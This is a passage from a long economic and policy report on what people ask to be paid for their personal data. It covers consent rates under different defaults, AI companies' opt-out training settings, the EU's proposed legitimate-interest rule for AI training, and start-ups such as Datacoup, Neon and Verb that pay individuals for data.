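| One person, or 30 people, who could profit by trading the scores with someone else | 39% to 42% |

More people refused to sell their scores to one recipient who could resell them than refused to sell to 30 recipients when Wu did not mention resale. This suggests that people objected to someone else profiting from their scores, and not only to the number of strangers who would see them. Among those still willing to sell, the possibility of resale raised the average asking price by 39 cents.

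People seem to react more strongly to resale when they can compare the offer with one that doesn't allow it. Across all four decisions, the odds of refusing were 2.8 times as high when the recipient could resell the data. In people's first decisions, when they had nothing to compare the offer with, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, and the asking price did not measurably change. In a side experiment with 500 people, each of whom saw only one version, Collis and colleagues found no difference between the prices for research and commercial use.

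This is a problem for the idea of spreading the cost of consent over many buyers. In the earlier example, one person's permission covers 20 developers and creates $10 of value at a cost of $7, including her $3 price. If she hears that 20 companies will profit from her data and raises her price to $7, the total cost rises to $11, which exceeds the $10 of value, and the sale falls through.

### Two readings of the privacy paradox

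People often tell researchers that they care about privacy and then give up their data for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) is the best-known demonstration. It followed more than 3,000 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were each given $100 in bitcoin and chose a digital wallet to keep it in. The wallets differed in how well they protected students from surveillance by companies, the public and the government.

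Small obstacles in the sign-up process made students choose less private wallets, often in sharp contrast with what they had said about privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance. The offer of a free pizza made them more willing to share their friends' email addresses. This is also a data externality, because the students were rewarded for sharing data about their friends, who got nothing. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the journal version published nine years later, draws much the same conclusions.

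Some economists think such choices reveal what people value, and that people who set aside their privacy concerns for a pizza never valued privacy much. Similarly, in an earlier survey that Acquisti and colleagues cite, most respondents said they were concerned about their privacy, but only 47% would pay anything to protect it. If these economists are right, developers should be able to get valid consent for very little money.

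The gift card experiment is the main problem for this view. If the 9.7% who paid $2 for anonymity show that few people care about privacy, then the 52.1% who refused to give it up for $2 show that most do. The women in the two groups differed only by chance, so one group's choices can't show what people really want while the other's are a mistake.

The competing explanation is that people do value privacy but cannot judge what they are giving up. The harm from a disclosure is uncertain and may come years later, while they get the pizza right away. If so, better information should change the price they ask.

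Collis and colleagues asked people to name a price for their data, then told them one of two facts. Some learned that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over three years. Others learned that Facebook had paid $400 to each affected user in a 2020 legal settlement over the misuse of their data. Everyone could then revise their price, and 28.6% did. Of those who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price, nearly always upwards, while those who had asked for more hardly changed theirs. Of 251 other people who could revise their price without new information, only 2.3% did.

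About half of the low bidders who saw the figure for Facebook's earnings changed their price, although logically it should have made no difference. The offers were random, so someone content with $100 gained nothing by holding out for $400. These bidders may have concluded that their data were more sensitive than they had thought, or $100 may now have seemed unfair. In either case, the asking price partly reflects what people believe the buyer earns.

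Facebook's average revenue per user is a poor guide to what one more archive is worth to an AI developer. News of an AI company's huge revenue could therefore raise *a* without changing *v*.

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation either, because prices still varied widely after people received the information. The researchers also tested 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, a group founded by former presidential candidate Andrew Yang to win users a share of technology companies' revenue. Their median price was higher, at $1,000, but they were just as likely as the other participants to revise it. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) also concludes from an online experiment that neither true preference nor ignorance, the usual explanations, is sufficient.

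Part of the answer may be that people want privacy for different reasons. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2022) separates a taste for privacy for its own sake from a wish to avoid consequences, such as a higher insurance premium. Someone who simply dislikes being watched may ask for about the same price after learning about the consequences.

On balance, the experiments fit the second reading better than the first, because defaults, suggested prices and news about earnings would hardly change a settled preference so much. But they don't show that everyone would ask for a lot if they knew more, since some people in the Facebook study learned about the $400 and still wanted less.

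Which of the two readings is right affects what a consent law would achieve. If people accept low prices only because they aren't thinking about resale or revenue, fewer would accept them once developers had to list every recipient, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require. A developer that based its budget on the prices people casually accept today would then have budgeted too little.

### Who sells cheaply

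A developer with a fixed budget will buy from the people who ask least, and they differ demographically from people who ask more. In the Facebook archive study, the median asking price was $558 for women and $1,000 for men, and $500 for Black users and $1,000 for White users. These differences remained after Collis and colleagues controlled for income, education, age, Facebook use and attitudes to privacy. People on low incomes also asked for less, in some comparisons about half as much as people on high incomes.

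Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that the people who asked the least for their data were younger, poorer, less educated and more likely to click on advertisements. These groups were also more easily swayed by defaults and suggested prices, so a design that collects more data can make that data less representative.

In a hypothetical population of 500 poorer and 500 richer people, a buyer offers $20 for personal data. 200 of the poorer people and 100 of the richer people accept, so the poorer group supplies 67% of the data. The buyer then makes sharing the default, and 350 poorer and 125 richer people share. The buyer gets 58% more data, but the poorer group's share rises to 74%. That share would fall to 50% if everyone shared, so changing the default can worsen the bias even though full participation would remove it.

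The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In the Spanish auctions, better-educated people tended to bid less for their browsing history on several kinds of site, older people bid less for their photos, and income made no clear difference. The correlations were modest and the groups small, but the results conflict with the American pattern. A developer could not assume that its sellers were young and poor and adjust the data accordingly.

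A buyer that records who its sellers are can give more weight to the missing groups or offer them more money. That means collecting more personal data, such as income and ethnicity, which people may also want to be paid for. Weighting does not help much if the people who refuse to sell differ from the sellers in ways the buyer can't record. For example, people who have been through a bankruptcy may keep their messages private for that reason, and the training data would then contain few conversations about bankruptcy.

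A developer may most need data from those missing people because, under the theorem of Tamine and her co-authors, the data that still add something to a large collection are unusual data. Offering everyone the same low price could therefore fill the collection with the data the developer needs least.

### What a single offer leaves out

Nearly all of these prices come from a single encounter with researchers. In a lasting market, people would sell repeatedly, hear what their friends had received and find out whether anything bad had happened. Their prices might then stabilize, but the experiments don't show at what level. A going rate of $2 might lower expectations, as the low price list did, or a report of large profits might raise them.

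Experiments with few sellers also cannot reproduce how other people's sales lead a person to accept less, as Beth did once Ana had sold. Resignation could also lead people to accept less. Wu points out that the participants at Cornell had good reason to believe that refusing would keep their scores private, whereas many people outside the laboratory assume that data brokers already know everything about them.

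A lasting market would change the data too. The students took the personality test before they knew they could sell the results, so they had no financial reason to make up answers. People who expected a monthly payment for their browsing history could leave a program running overnight to visit websites for them.

None of these experiments priced data for AI training. The Facebook archive is the nearest equivalent to a person's conversations with a chatbot because it contained private messages, but people may tell a chatbot things they would not write to a friend. A voice recording could also be used to imitate the speaker. An illustrator or a singer has to consider lost work as well as lost privacy, and might sensibly ask for far more than someone selling a list of likes.

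The researchers also bore most of the transaction costs, including payment for people's time, and the asking prices do not include these costs. Carrascal and colleagues gave every participant a €10 voucher for taking part, more than 20 times the median payment for the data. At Cornell, participants earned at least $2 for a 15-minute survey, while the highest price on the list for their scores was $2.99.

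## What people do when services ask for consent

Outside the laboratory, nobody hands out vouchers for the time it takes to answer a request for consent. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how much time Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they used. Policies on the 75 most popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, that is ten minutes per policy. Audience figures from the research company Nielsen suggested that the average American visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people were spending about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own figures multiply out to 244.)

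Many people who open a privacy policy only want to find one thing in it, so McDonald and Cranor also ran an online test in which 212 volunteers had to find a company's street address near the end of its policy. They took about six minutes. At that rate, searching the policies of the estimated 1,462 sites a person visits in a year would take 154 hours. The number of sites is the least certain figure, because Nielsen counted them only by week and by month, and the researchers had to extrapolate to a year.

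The cost of reading a single policy doesn't depend on that extrapolation. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average hourly wage, or $4.48, so ten minutes of reading costs 75 cents. They also cite a price of 40 cents per user per month for a full record of someone's clicks. A buyer who paid people for the time to read one policy would therefore have spent more than a month of browsing history sold for, before paying anything for the data itself.

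### Cookie banners

With a cookie banner, people can give or refuse consent in a click or two. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use some of them to follow people from site to site. EU law requires websites to ask before storing any cookie the service doesn't need.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different consent banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen than to one elsewhere. They were also more willing to accept tracking when given a plain yes or no than when asked to choose among categories or companies. The results suggested that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies, the kind advertisers use, if every box started unticked.

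That figure is so low partly because people had to act to agree but could simply ignore the banner if they didn't want to. Most websites make agreeing easier than refusing. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum standards they derived from European law. They then tested common designs on 40 people. Moving the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding detailed choices to the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

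Suppose 60 out of 100 visitors accept cookies when both buttons are on the first page. By that estimate, about 82 will accept once the reject button is a click further away, so 22 of the consents the website records depend on where it put the button. The estimate comes from a small sample of 40 people, though the much larger German experiment also found that nudges of this sort have a big effect.

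### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote the question, which uses the word "track", and the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Before then, tracking was on by default. Owners could limit it in a setting, but industry estimates generally put the share who had done so at under a third.

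The analytics company Flurry reported that only about 4% of American users were allowing tracking in the first weeks after the change. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, put the figure above 40% among people who saw the prompt, and its competitor Adjust has more recently reported about 35%. The companies track different apps and count users differently, so there is no single consent rate for the prompt. App makers can also affect how many people consent by choosing when to ask and by first showing their own screen explaining why they want permission.

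Apple forbids apps to offer people compensation for consenting. The consent prompt has therefore reached hundreds of millions of people but provides no evidence of the price at which they would agree.

Apple's design is also slanted, toward refusal. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined the company €150 million for how it introduced the prompt. One of the authority's complaints was that people only had to refuse tracking once but had to agree twice, because many publishers also had to show their own consent request to comply with EU law.

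### Pay or consent

Some European websites, many of them newspapers, let people in only if they accept tracking or buy a subscription. The privacy group noyb, which opposes this practice, says that 99.9% of people consent to tracking when given this choice, although only 3% to 10% want personalised advertising.

A consent rate of 99.9% mostly shows that hardly anyone will pay the fee or bother to set up the subscription. It also leaves out people who close the page. Meta charged €9.99 a month on the web when it introduced a choice like this for Facebook and Instagram in the EU in November 2023. The median respondent in Winegar and Sunstein's survey would have paid only $5 a month for data privacy, so many people who cared about privacy would have clicked "accept". Meta later cut the fee to €5.99. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered a free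 version that used less personal data, and Meta agreed to offer one from January 2026.

### People who go along with either default

The iPhone figures allow a rough guess at how many people feel strongly enough about tracking to act. Suppose, in round numbers consistent with the estimates above, that 25% of users turn tracking off when it starts on, and 35% allow it when an app has to ask. If everyone who turns it off would also refuse when asked, then 25% refuse under either rule, 35% agree under either rule, and the other 40% are tracked only when tracking starts on. The same people, with the same opinions, would then be counted as 75% consenting under an opt-out rule and 35% under an opt-in rule.

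Even the 25% and the 35% may not reflect informed choices. Someone may refuse because "track" sounds sinister, without knowing what the app would do, or accept because a friend is waiting for a reply. So neither a low nor a high consent rate shows that people considered their decision. To find out whether people understood, a researcher would have to ask them afterwards what they had agreed to, and see whether they changed their minds once they knew, as Collis and colleagues did with Facebook's revenue.

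### How AI companies set the default

Chatbot companies mostly use an opt-out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. The pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller training switch that was already on. People who left the switch on also let the company keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

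Businesses get the opposite default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on corporate customers' data unless the customer agrees. These customers have lawyers to read the terms, and they can take large contracts elsewhere. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped a data labour union would give everyone else roughly the same bargaining power.

Social media companies have taken a similar approach to posts. In May 2025, Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU, except those who had filled in an objection form. LinkedIn began training on its European members' data that November and gave them a setting to opt out.

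Figures on how many people object are scarce, and the large developers do not routinely publish them. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 German users of Meta's services, commissioned by noyb, only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI, but this doesn't show how many of the others filed an objection. People who dislike a use of their data may not object at first, but that can change quickly. Since 2018, patients in England have been able to stop the health service from using their records for research and planning. The Observer reported that more than a million did so in one month of 2021, after news coverage of a plan to collect family doctors' records. The objection rate before that month was evidently a poor measure of what patients wanted.

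### Who reads the chats

ChatGPT's training switch is labelled "Improve the model for everyone". *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that, as part of this improvement, OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real conversations under the codename Project Lily. A contractor reads what the user wrote, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies.

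The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which may include where in the world they live. OpenAI runs conversations through a program that removes personal details, but acknowledges that the program misses some. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor was analysing them.

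These people may well have agreed to training, at least by leaving the setting on, but the word "training" suggests that a machine, rather than a person, will read their chats. Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read them. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Google's Gemini, by contrast, carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human reviewers for the chats of people who have its own setting on, once account identifiers have been removed.

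Leaving out the usernames may not settle the legal question in Europe. As Constantin points out, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient couldn't identify them.

Project Lily also combines by-product data with commissioned data. OpenAI pays contractors for their ratings but pays nothing for the conversations they rate.

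### Europe moves towards training without consent

Chatbot users at least have a setting that controls whether their chats are used for training. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) study people who influence AI systems without any direct contract with them, such as someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set. Often the only request for consent these people receive is in a platform's terms of service, which Ajmani and colleagues argue are too broad to produce real consent. Developers have ways to inform the participants in a small research project, but nobody knows whether these would work for millions of people.

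The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to use personal data without consent on several grounds. One is legitimate interest, which applies if a company has a lawful purpose and needs the data for it, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Developers already often rely on this ground to train AI, although this use has been legally contested (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this use into the GDPR as Article 88c. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that also covers data intermediaries.

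The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected the article outright in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September the Council had moved the idea to a recital, which is part of a law's explanatory preamble. Companies complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, that a recital would not give them certainty and that countries might interpret it differently.

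On 21 October 2026 the Council gave them most of what they wanted by agreeing on a position that restores the rule as Article 88bis. Under it, developers could rely on legitimate interest to build and run an AI system. Training data could contain sensitive information, such as health data, only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

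Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), but they were not united in defending privacy. Germany had been pushing to loosen the GDPR further, and Estonia, along with Latvia and Bulgaria, had objected to the AI rule because the GDPR has so far avoided singling out particular technologies.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagreed strongly as they worked through more than 1,500 amendments. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, thinks Europe will never have leading technology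 companies unless it allows them to use data.

The best argument for the Council's rule is that asking everyone is unworkable. The EU has about 450 million people. If one developer asked each of them to read a ten-minute notice, the reading would take 75 million hours in total, and there are many developers. Most people mentioned on a web page have left no contact address there. To ask their permission, a developer would first have to work out who they were, which means collecting more personal data about them. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, adds that the law needs to be clear about whether training can rely on legitimate interest.

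In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company and things they typed into chats decades ago. He had told The Irish Times that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" (*Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). He also expects the largest American platforms to gain most, because they hold the most data.

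Cornelißen and noyb disagree about how much protection the text would leave. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the test that weighs a company's interest against the individual's, while noyb thinks the company's interest would be presumed to prevail, in which case the test would rarely protect anyone.

The right to object also looks weaker than in the Commission's original proposal, which would have made it unconditional. The Council instead refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires people to object on grounds relating to their own situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling reasons. (For direct marketing, the right is absolute.) Either version helps only people who know that a company has their data, and ideally they need to know before the company trains on it, because removing one person's contribution from a finished model is difficult.

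The argument that asking for consent is impracticable is much stronger for text collected from the open web than for data from a company's own users. The Council's rule would also excuse Meta, Google and OpenAI, which have an account for each user, already show them prompts, and could quickly ask them for consent to training.

Companies might lose little model accuracy by asking their own users for consent, even if most users said no or ignored the question. On the earlier guess, an opt-in would leave a company with 35% of its users' data and an opt-out with 75%, slightly more than double. If chats followed the pattern that Jones and Tonetti cite for images, with about 6% fewer errors for each doubling of the data, the opt-in model would make roughly 7% more errors. This estimate assumes that the people who agree resemble those who don't, which the pricing experiments give some reason to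 doubt, and chats may not follow the image pattern at all.

The Council did little to make asking for consent easier. The Commission had also proposed letting people set their tracking preferences once, in their browser, and requiring websites to respect them. The Council dropped this after Germany and France resisted, fearing harm to the European economy. It kept a rule that people must be able to refuse cookies with one click, and a website would have to wait four months before asking again. A browser signal could in principle have carried an objection to AI training too. Without one, people would have to find out which developers held their data and object to each separately.

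## Companies that tried to buy data directly from individuals

Few of the prompts people click through offer them money. Start-ups have been trying to get people paid for their data since 2005, when the American entrepreneur Seth Goldstein wrote a manifesto claiming that people have a right to own the record of what they look at online and to earn money from it. His project produced Root Vault, a browser extension that stored people's browsing history so they could sell it. According to Money's *Forget Facebook, Meet The Company That Will Pay You*, Goldstein never found enough users, and the housing crisis then wiped out his main customers, mortgage brokers looking for leads.

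More companies followed in the early 2010s. *Selling one's behavioral data*, a study by the French telecoms company Orange, lists Datacoup, Personal and Personal Black Box in the United States, Handshake in Britain and Yes Profile in France. They asked people to hand over data from their social networks, enter what they planned to buy, and sometimes join focus groups or test products. Handshake suggested that a participant could make up to £15,000 a year. Yes Profile estimated €60 to €100 a month, and Personal Black Box gave a range of $50 to $500.

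In a 2014 trial, Datacoup paid people a flat $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and card transactions, as VCPost's *New York startup Datacoup wants your data for $8 a month* (2014) reported. When it opened to the public, it had just over 1,200 active test users and a waiting list of more than 10,000, according to Sustainable Brands' *Datacoup Lets Users Unlock the Value of Their Personal Data*. Paying 1,200 people at that rate costs about $115,000 a year, so Datacoup needed to sell their data for at least that much to cover the payments.

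### What advertisers paid for a profile

The most likely buyers were advertisers, and *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* (Olejnik, Tran and Castelluccia, 2014), a study from INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, measured what they were paying. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange sends the page's address and the visitor's cookie identifier to many bidders, who compete for the ad space in under a tenth of a second. The exchange then notifies the winner of the price through the visitor's browser. About a quarter of these notices were unencrypted, and the study collected 40,186 prices from them. The average price for a thousand ads was $0.69 in the United States, $0.36 in France and $0.24 in Japan.

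These prices cover the advertising space as well as the data. To measure how much the data added to the price, the researchers sent automated browsers with invented histories to the same set of websites. Advertisers paid $0.41 per thousand ads to reach a browser with no history and $0.58 to reach one with a history. They paid $1.20 if the browser had also looked at five products on a jeweller's site. An ordinary browsing history raised the price by 17 cents per thousand ads. In the Spanish auctions that Carrascal and his co-authors ran, the median person wanted €7 for a single item of browsing history.

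Olejnik and colleagues also made a rough estimate of what advertisers spend on targeting one person for a year. One volunteer visited 50 websites and saw 40 ads in a day. If 30% of the ads were targeted and each cost $0.0005, advertisers were spending 18 cents a month on targeted ads for that person, or $2.16 a year. (Orange gives the person's potential earnings as $0.432 a year, but in the original paper that figure is the ad exchanges' commission.) A browsing history adds 17 cents to the price of a thousand ads, which at 12 targeted ads a day comes to only 74 cents a year.

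That estimate is probably low, since it covers one kind of advertising and one volunteer. A more generous calculation appeared in 2012 on the blog Reaction Wheel, whose author had spent several years trying to build such a business. American advertisers spent about $130 per internet user in 2011, and he guessed that about $15 of that was open to outside sellers of data. Many sellers would compete for the $15, and the start-up would take a commission, so he expected each person to receive perhaps a dollar a year.

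| Amount per person | Per year |
|---|---|
| Handshake's suggested maximum | £15,000 |
| Yes Profile's estimate | Up to €1,200 |
| Datacoup's trial payment | $96 |
| Advertising money open to outside data sellers (Reaction Wheel) | $15.21 |
| Spending on targeted ads, including the space (Olejnik and colleagues) | $2.16 |
| The part of that spending due to browsing history | About $0.74 |

In June 2013 the Financial Times published a calculator that priced readers' profiles at the rates American data brokers charged. The average profile came to about 20 cents, according to Orange. A person's age, sex and location were worth $0.0005 together, and a plan to buy a car was worth about $0.0021. These prices are for a single sale, and a broker can sell the same profile repeatedly, but Datacoup would have had to sell a 20-cent profile to 40 buyers every month to cover its monthly $8 payment.

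### Later firms and paid research panels

CitizenMe, a London company, let businesses pay people directly for their social media data and survey answers. A comment posted in the company's name on the marketing blog Customer Experience Matrix (2018) put earnings at $10 a month and rising. *The quest to reclaim our data* (Foroudi, 2019) reported a worldwide average of about £5 a month. That included pay for surveys, so the social media data alone earned less. CitizenMe's founder told Foroudi that only half of its users came for the cash, while the rest wanted to learn about themselves or donate their data to charity. Digi Me, a rival that offered useful apps instead of payment, had 100,000 users.

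Invisibly, BigToken and Killi all offered to pay people for their data around 2021. BigToken's chief revenue officer told Communications of the ACM that its users averaged about $15 a week, or $780 a year. But none of the largest firms of this kind took in more than $10 million a year. Even if a firm paid out all of that revenue, it could pay $780 each to fewer than 13,000 people. Killi paid in points exchangeable for gift cards or cryptocurrency. Invisibly was already moving away from licensing data to other companies. It planned to pay people for rating the articles and ads in a personalised feed, which is closer to paying for their attention. There is no sign that Invisibly or CitizenMe has since reached a large scale.

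Some big companies pay individuals for by-product data, but only a small number of people. Digital Trends reported that Facebook paid participants in a research app, some as young as 13, $20 a month for data on how they used their phones. Google has paid up to $1.50 a week to people it invited by postcard to join a tracking study, according to the Florida television station 10 Tampa Bay. Facebook's $20 is more than 100 times the INRIA estimate of monthly spending on targeted ads. A company can pay a research panel this much because a few thousand people can represent a whole country, so it has little use for everyone else's data.

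### Why the early companies failed

According to Orange, the main problem was that advertisers didn't need to ask people for their data. Without explicit consent, they collected it through their own websites and apps and got more from advertising companies. The auction study supports this. An exchange sends the page's address to every bidder, so even the losing bidders learn what the visitor is reading, and they pay nothing for it. Olejnik and colleagues calculated that in some cases one company could learn 27% of a person's browsing history this way.

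Selling data also did nothing to stop other companies from collecting it. Yes Profile promised people that they would own their profile again, but signing up did not block any trackers. Its members only added another copy of their data to those already in circulation, so they could not offer buyers anything exclusive.

The evidence that one profile was worth only cents is also strong, because the auction prices, the brokers' rates and the Reaction Wheel calculation all support it. Olejnik and colleagues suggest that data were cheap because they were so easy to collect. A ban on tracking without consent might therefore have raised the price, though probably not by much. Advertisers paid 76 cents more per thousand ads to reach a browser that had looked only at jewellery than to reach a newcomer. At that rate, they would have spent about $3.33 more a year on a person who saw 12 targeted ads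 a day and looked like a jewellery shopper every day. The start-ups also had to find, persuade and pay each person separately, while the large data companies, according to Reaction Wheel, gathered their records for much less than 10 cents a person.

The evidence on fraud is much weaker. A flat $8 a month gives people a reason to open a second account under an invented name, and the INRIA experiment shows how hard a fake can be to spot. Advertisers in that experiment paid almost three times as much to reach a computer program posing as a jewellery shopper as they did to reach a newcomer. But neither Orange nor Reaction Wheel names fraud as a cause of failure. These companies may have been too small, and paid too little, to attract much of it.

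### Neon's recorded phone calls

Start-ups now hope to sell personal data to AI developers instead of advertisers. In September 2025 an app called Neon began paying Americans for recordings of their phone calls, which it said it would sell to AI companies after removing personal details. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and 15 cents for calls to anyone else, up to $30 a day, according to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*. It also paid $30 for each referral.

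Neon recorded only its own user's side of a call unless the other person also had the app. It did this to avoid breaking laws against intercepting calls, according to the German technology site heise online. Neon's terms also allowed it to display the recordings in public, as heise online's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything* points out.

Neon rose from 476th among social networking apps in Apple's American store on 18 September to second within a week, according to 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls*. Techlomedia (2025) reported more than 75,000 downloads in a single day. If those 75,000 people had all recorded up to the daily limit, Neon would have owed them $2.25 million a day.

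Reporters at TechCrunch then discovered that any logged-in user of Neon could access other users' phone numbers, the numbers they had called, and their call recordings and transcripts. Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down (Engadget, *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*). Users could not withdraw their money while the app was offline. Kiam apologised by email and promised that Neon would soon return and pay them everything they had earned, plus a bonus.

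Neon's rise shows that a clear cash price can attract sellers very quickly, but it shows little about what buyers would pay. An hour of conversation between two users cost the company $36, which looks more like a wage than the price of a profile. Some people apparently treated it as a job. Techlomedia reported signs that users were making long calls to secretly record the people around them for money. Two friends could also have earned $30 each by leaving a line open next to a radio for 100 minutes. Recordings like these are neither by-product data, because people make them to get paid, nor commissioned data, because no buyer has asked for them.

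### Verb's marketplace

Verb began as an opinion research tool from the youth polling company Generation Lab. In May 2025 the company offered people $50 or more a month to install a phone tracker that followed what they browsed, bought and streamed (Axios, *Gen Z's new side hustle*, 2025). Verb used the data to build a "digital twin" of each person, and clients could ask the twins questions such as where women under 30 get their news. The company wanted 5,000 users by September. At $50 a month each, they would cost $3 million a year, which is plausible for a research panel that many clients share.

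In August 2026 Verb opened a marketplace where people set a price for their data and any company can buy it. Verb suggests a price based on how much they share. People can exclude whole categories of data, such as searches, and name companies they refuse to sell to. Verb leaves out passwords, text messages and health data. In Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026), its chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said he expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers and that the marketplace could create "a completely new asset class". The World Economic Forum had described personal data that way in 2011. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) shows that Beschloss was still speaking for the company in October 2026. But no AI developer is publicly known to have bought data from Verb or Neon, and Verb has not yet shown how much its sellers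 earn.

SignSplit launched in October 2026 with $400 million and a plan to pay people for what they contribute to AI, according to *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026). The company is too new to have a track record.

Meta's discount for customers who let it train on their data is the clearest example of an AI developer paying users for by-product data. Its Muse Spark 1.3 model normally costs $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. With the discount, the prices fall to $0.10 and $0.20, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). A programmer who sends 10 million tokens a month and gets 1 million back would pay $16.75 to keep the data private and $1.20 to share it, so Meta is in effect offering $15.55 a month for it.

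Meta avoids several of the start-ups' problems. It already has an account and a billing arrangement with each customer, so making the offer costs it almost nothing. People also can't make money by inventing prompts, because even discounted use costs money. But the offer still falls well short of a personal data market, because customers can spend the $15.55 only on Meta's service and cannot take the same data to a higher bidder. Many prompts may also contain an employer's code, which the programmer might have no right to sell.

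### Whether AI changes the economics

Verb is betting that developers, having used up much of the public web, will now pay for data they cannot scrape. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying chats, emails and meeting recordings from other businesses. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Google agreed to pay $10 million for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. That is at most about 1.7 cents a message. At that rate, someone who writes 5,000 messages a year would produce up to about $83 worth, far more than advertisers ever paid for a browsing history.

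AI developers do not already have people's private messages and calls, so a person's contribution of these may be worth more than a few cents. This helps Verb less, because it leaves out text messages and sells information about shopping and social media use, much of which trackers and platforms already collect.

Private messages also usually have a second possible seller. Spirit's staff wrote the emails, but the airline held the archive. A developer that wants 500 million messages can buy them all from one such company, or it can buy 5,000 each from 100,000 people. Even if both sets cost the same, buying from individuals takes 100,000 agreements instead of one.

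Individual sellers are just as easy to replace when the buyer is an AI developer. A developer that needs 10,000 hours of phone calls could get them from 2,000 people who each record five hours, and it can ignore anyone who asks for more than the going rate. Verb lets people name their own price, but this gives them no power over a buyer who can sort the list and start with the cheapest. Member-owned ventures such as LunaDNA and Vana have tried to overcome this problem by pooling people's data.

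Fraud is likely to be a bigger problem than it was for Datacoup, because the payments are larger and a language model can write a year of believable messages in minutes. A buyer would have to check that each seller is a real person and that the conversations took place, and the cost of checking would come out of the $83.

The hardest new problem is that private conversations involve other people, and only one participant may have agreed to sell the recording. A browsing history, by contrast, is mostly about one person. Neon recorded only its user's side of a phone call, but this does not fully protect the other person, because a remark like "I'm so sorry about your diagnosis" still reveals something about them. That person cannot prevent this by deleting the app, as Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) notes, because the recording is made on someone else's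 phone.

Asking everyone in a conversation for consent would drastically shrink the supply of data. If 35% of people say yes, roughly the share who allow tracking on iPhones, and they decide independently, everyone will agree in only 12% of two-person calls and 0.5% of five-person group chats. Friends probably make similar decisions, which would raise both figures, but each person might also want to be paid.

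American courts are now considering what people can demand after someone else chooses to record them. In July 2026 a woman in Florida sued Granola, which makes an AI notetaking app, alleging that it secretly captured her video calls, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Rival apps appear as a participant in the meeting, but Granola allegedly does not. Another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, describes a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose conversations Granola recorded. The firm sees a weakness in the federal claim, because federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one participant consents. California law generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further for AI training, since one caller's consent would not cover what a recording reveals about the other.

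## Data cooperatives and officially certified data intermediaries

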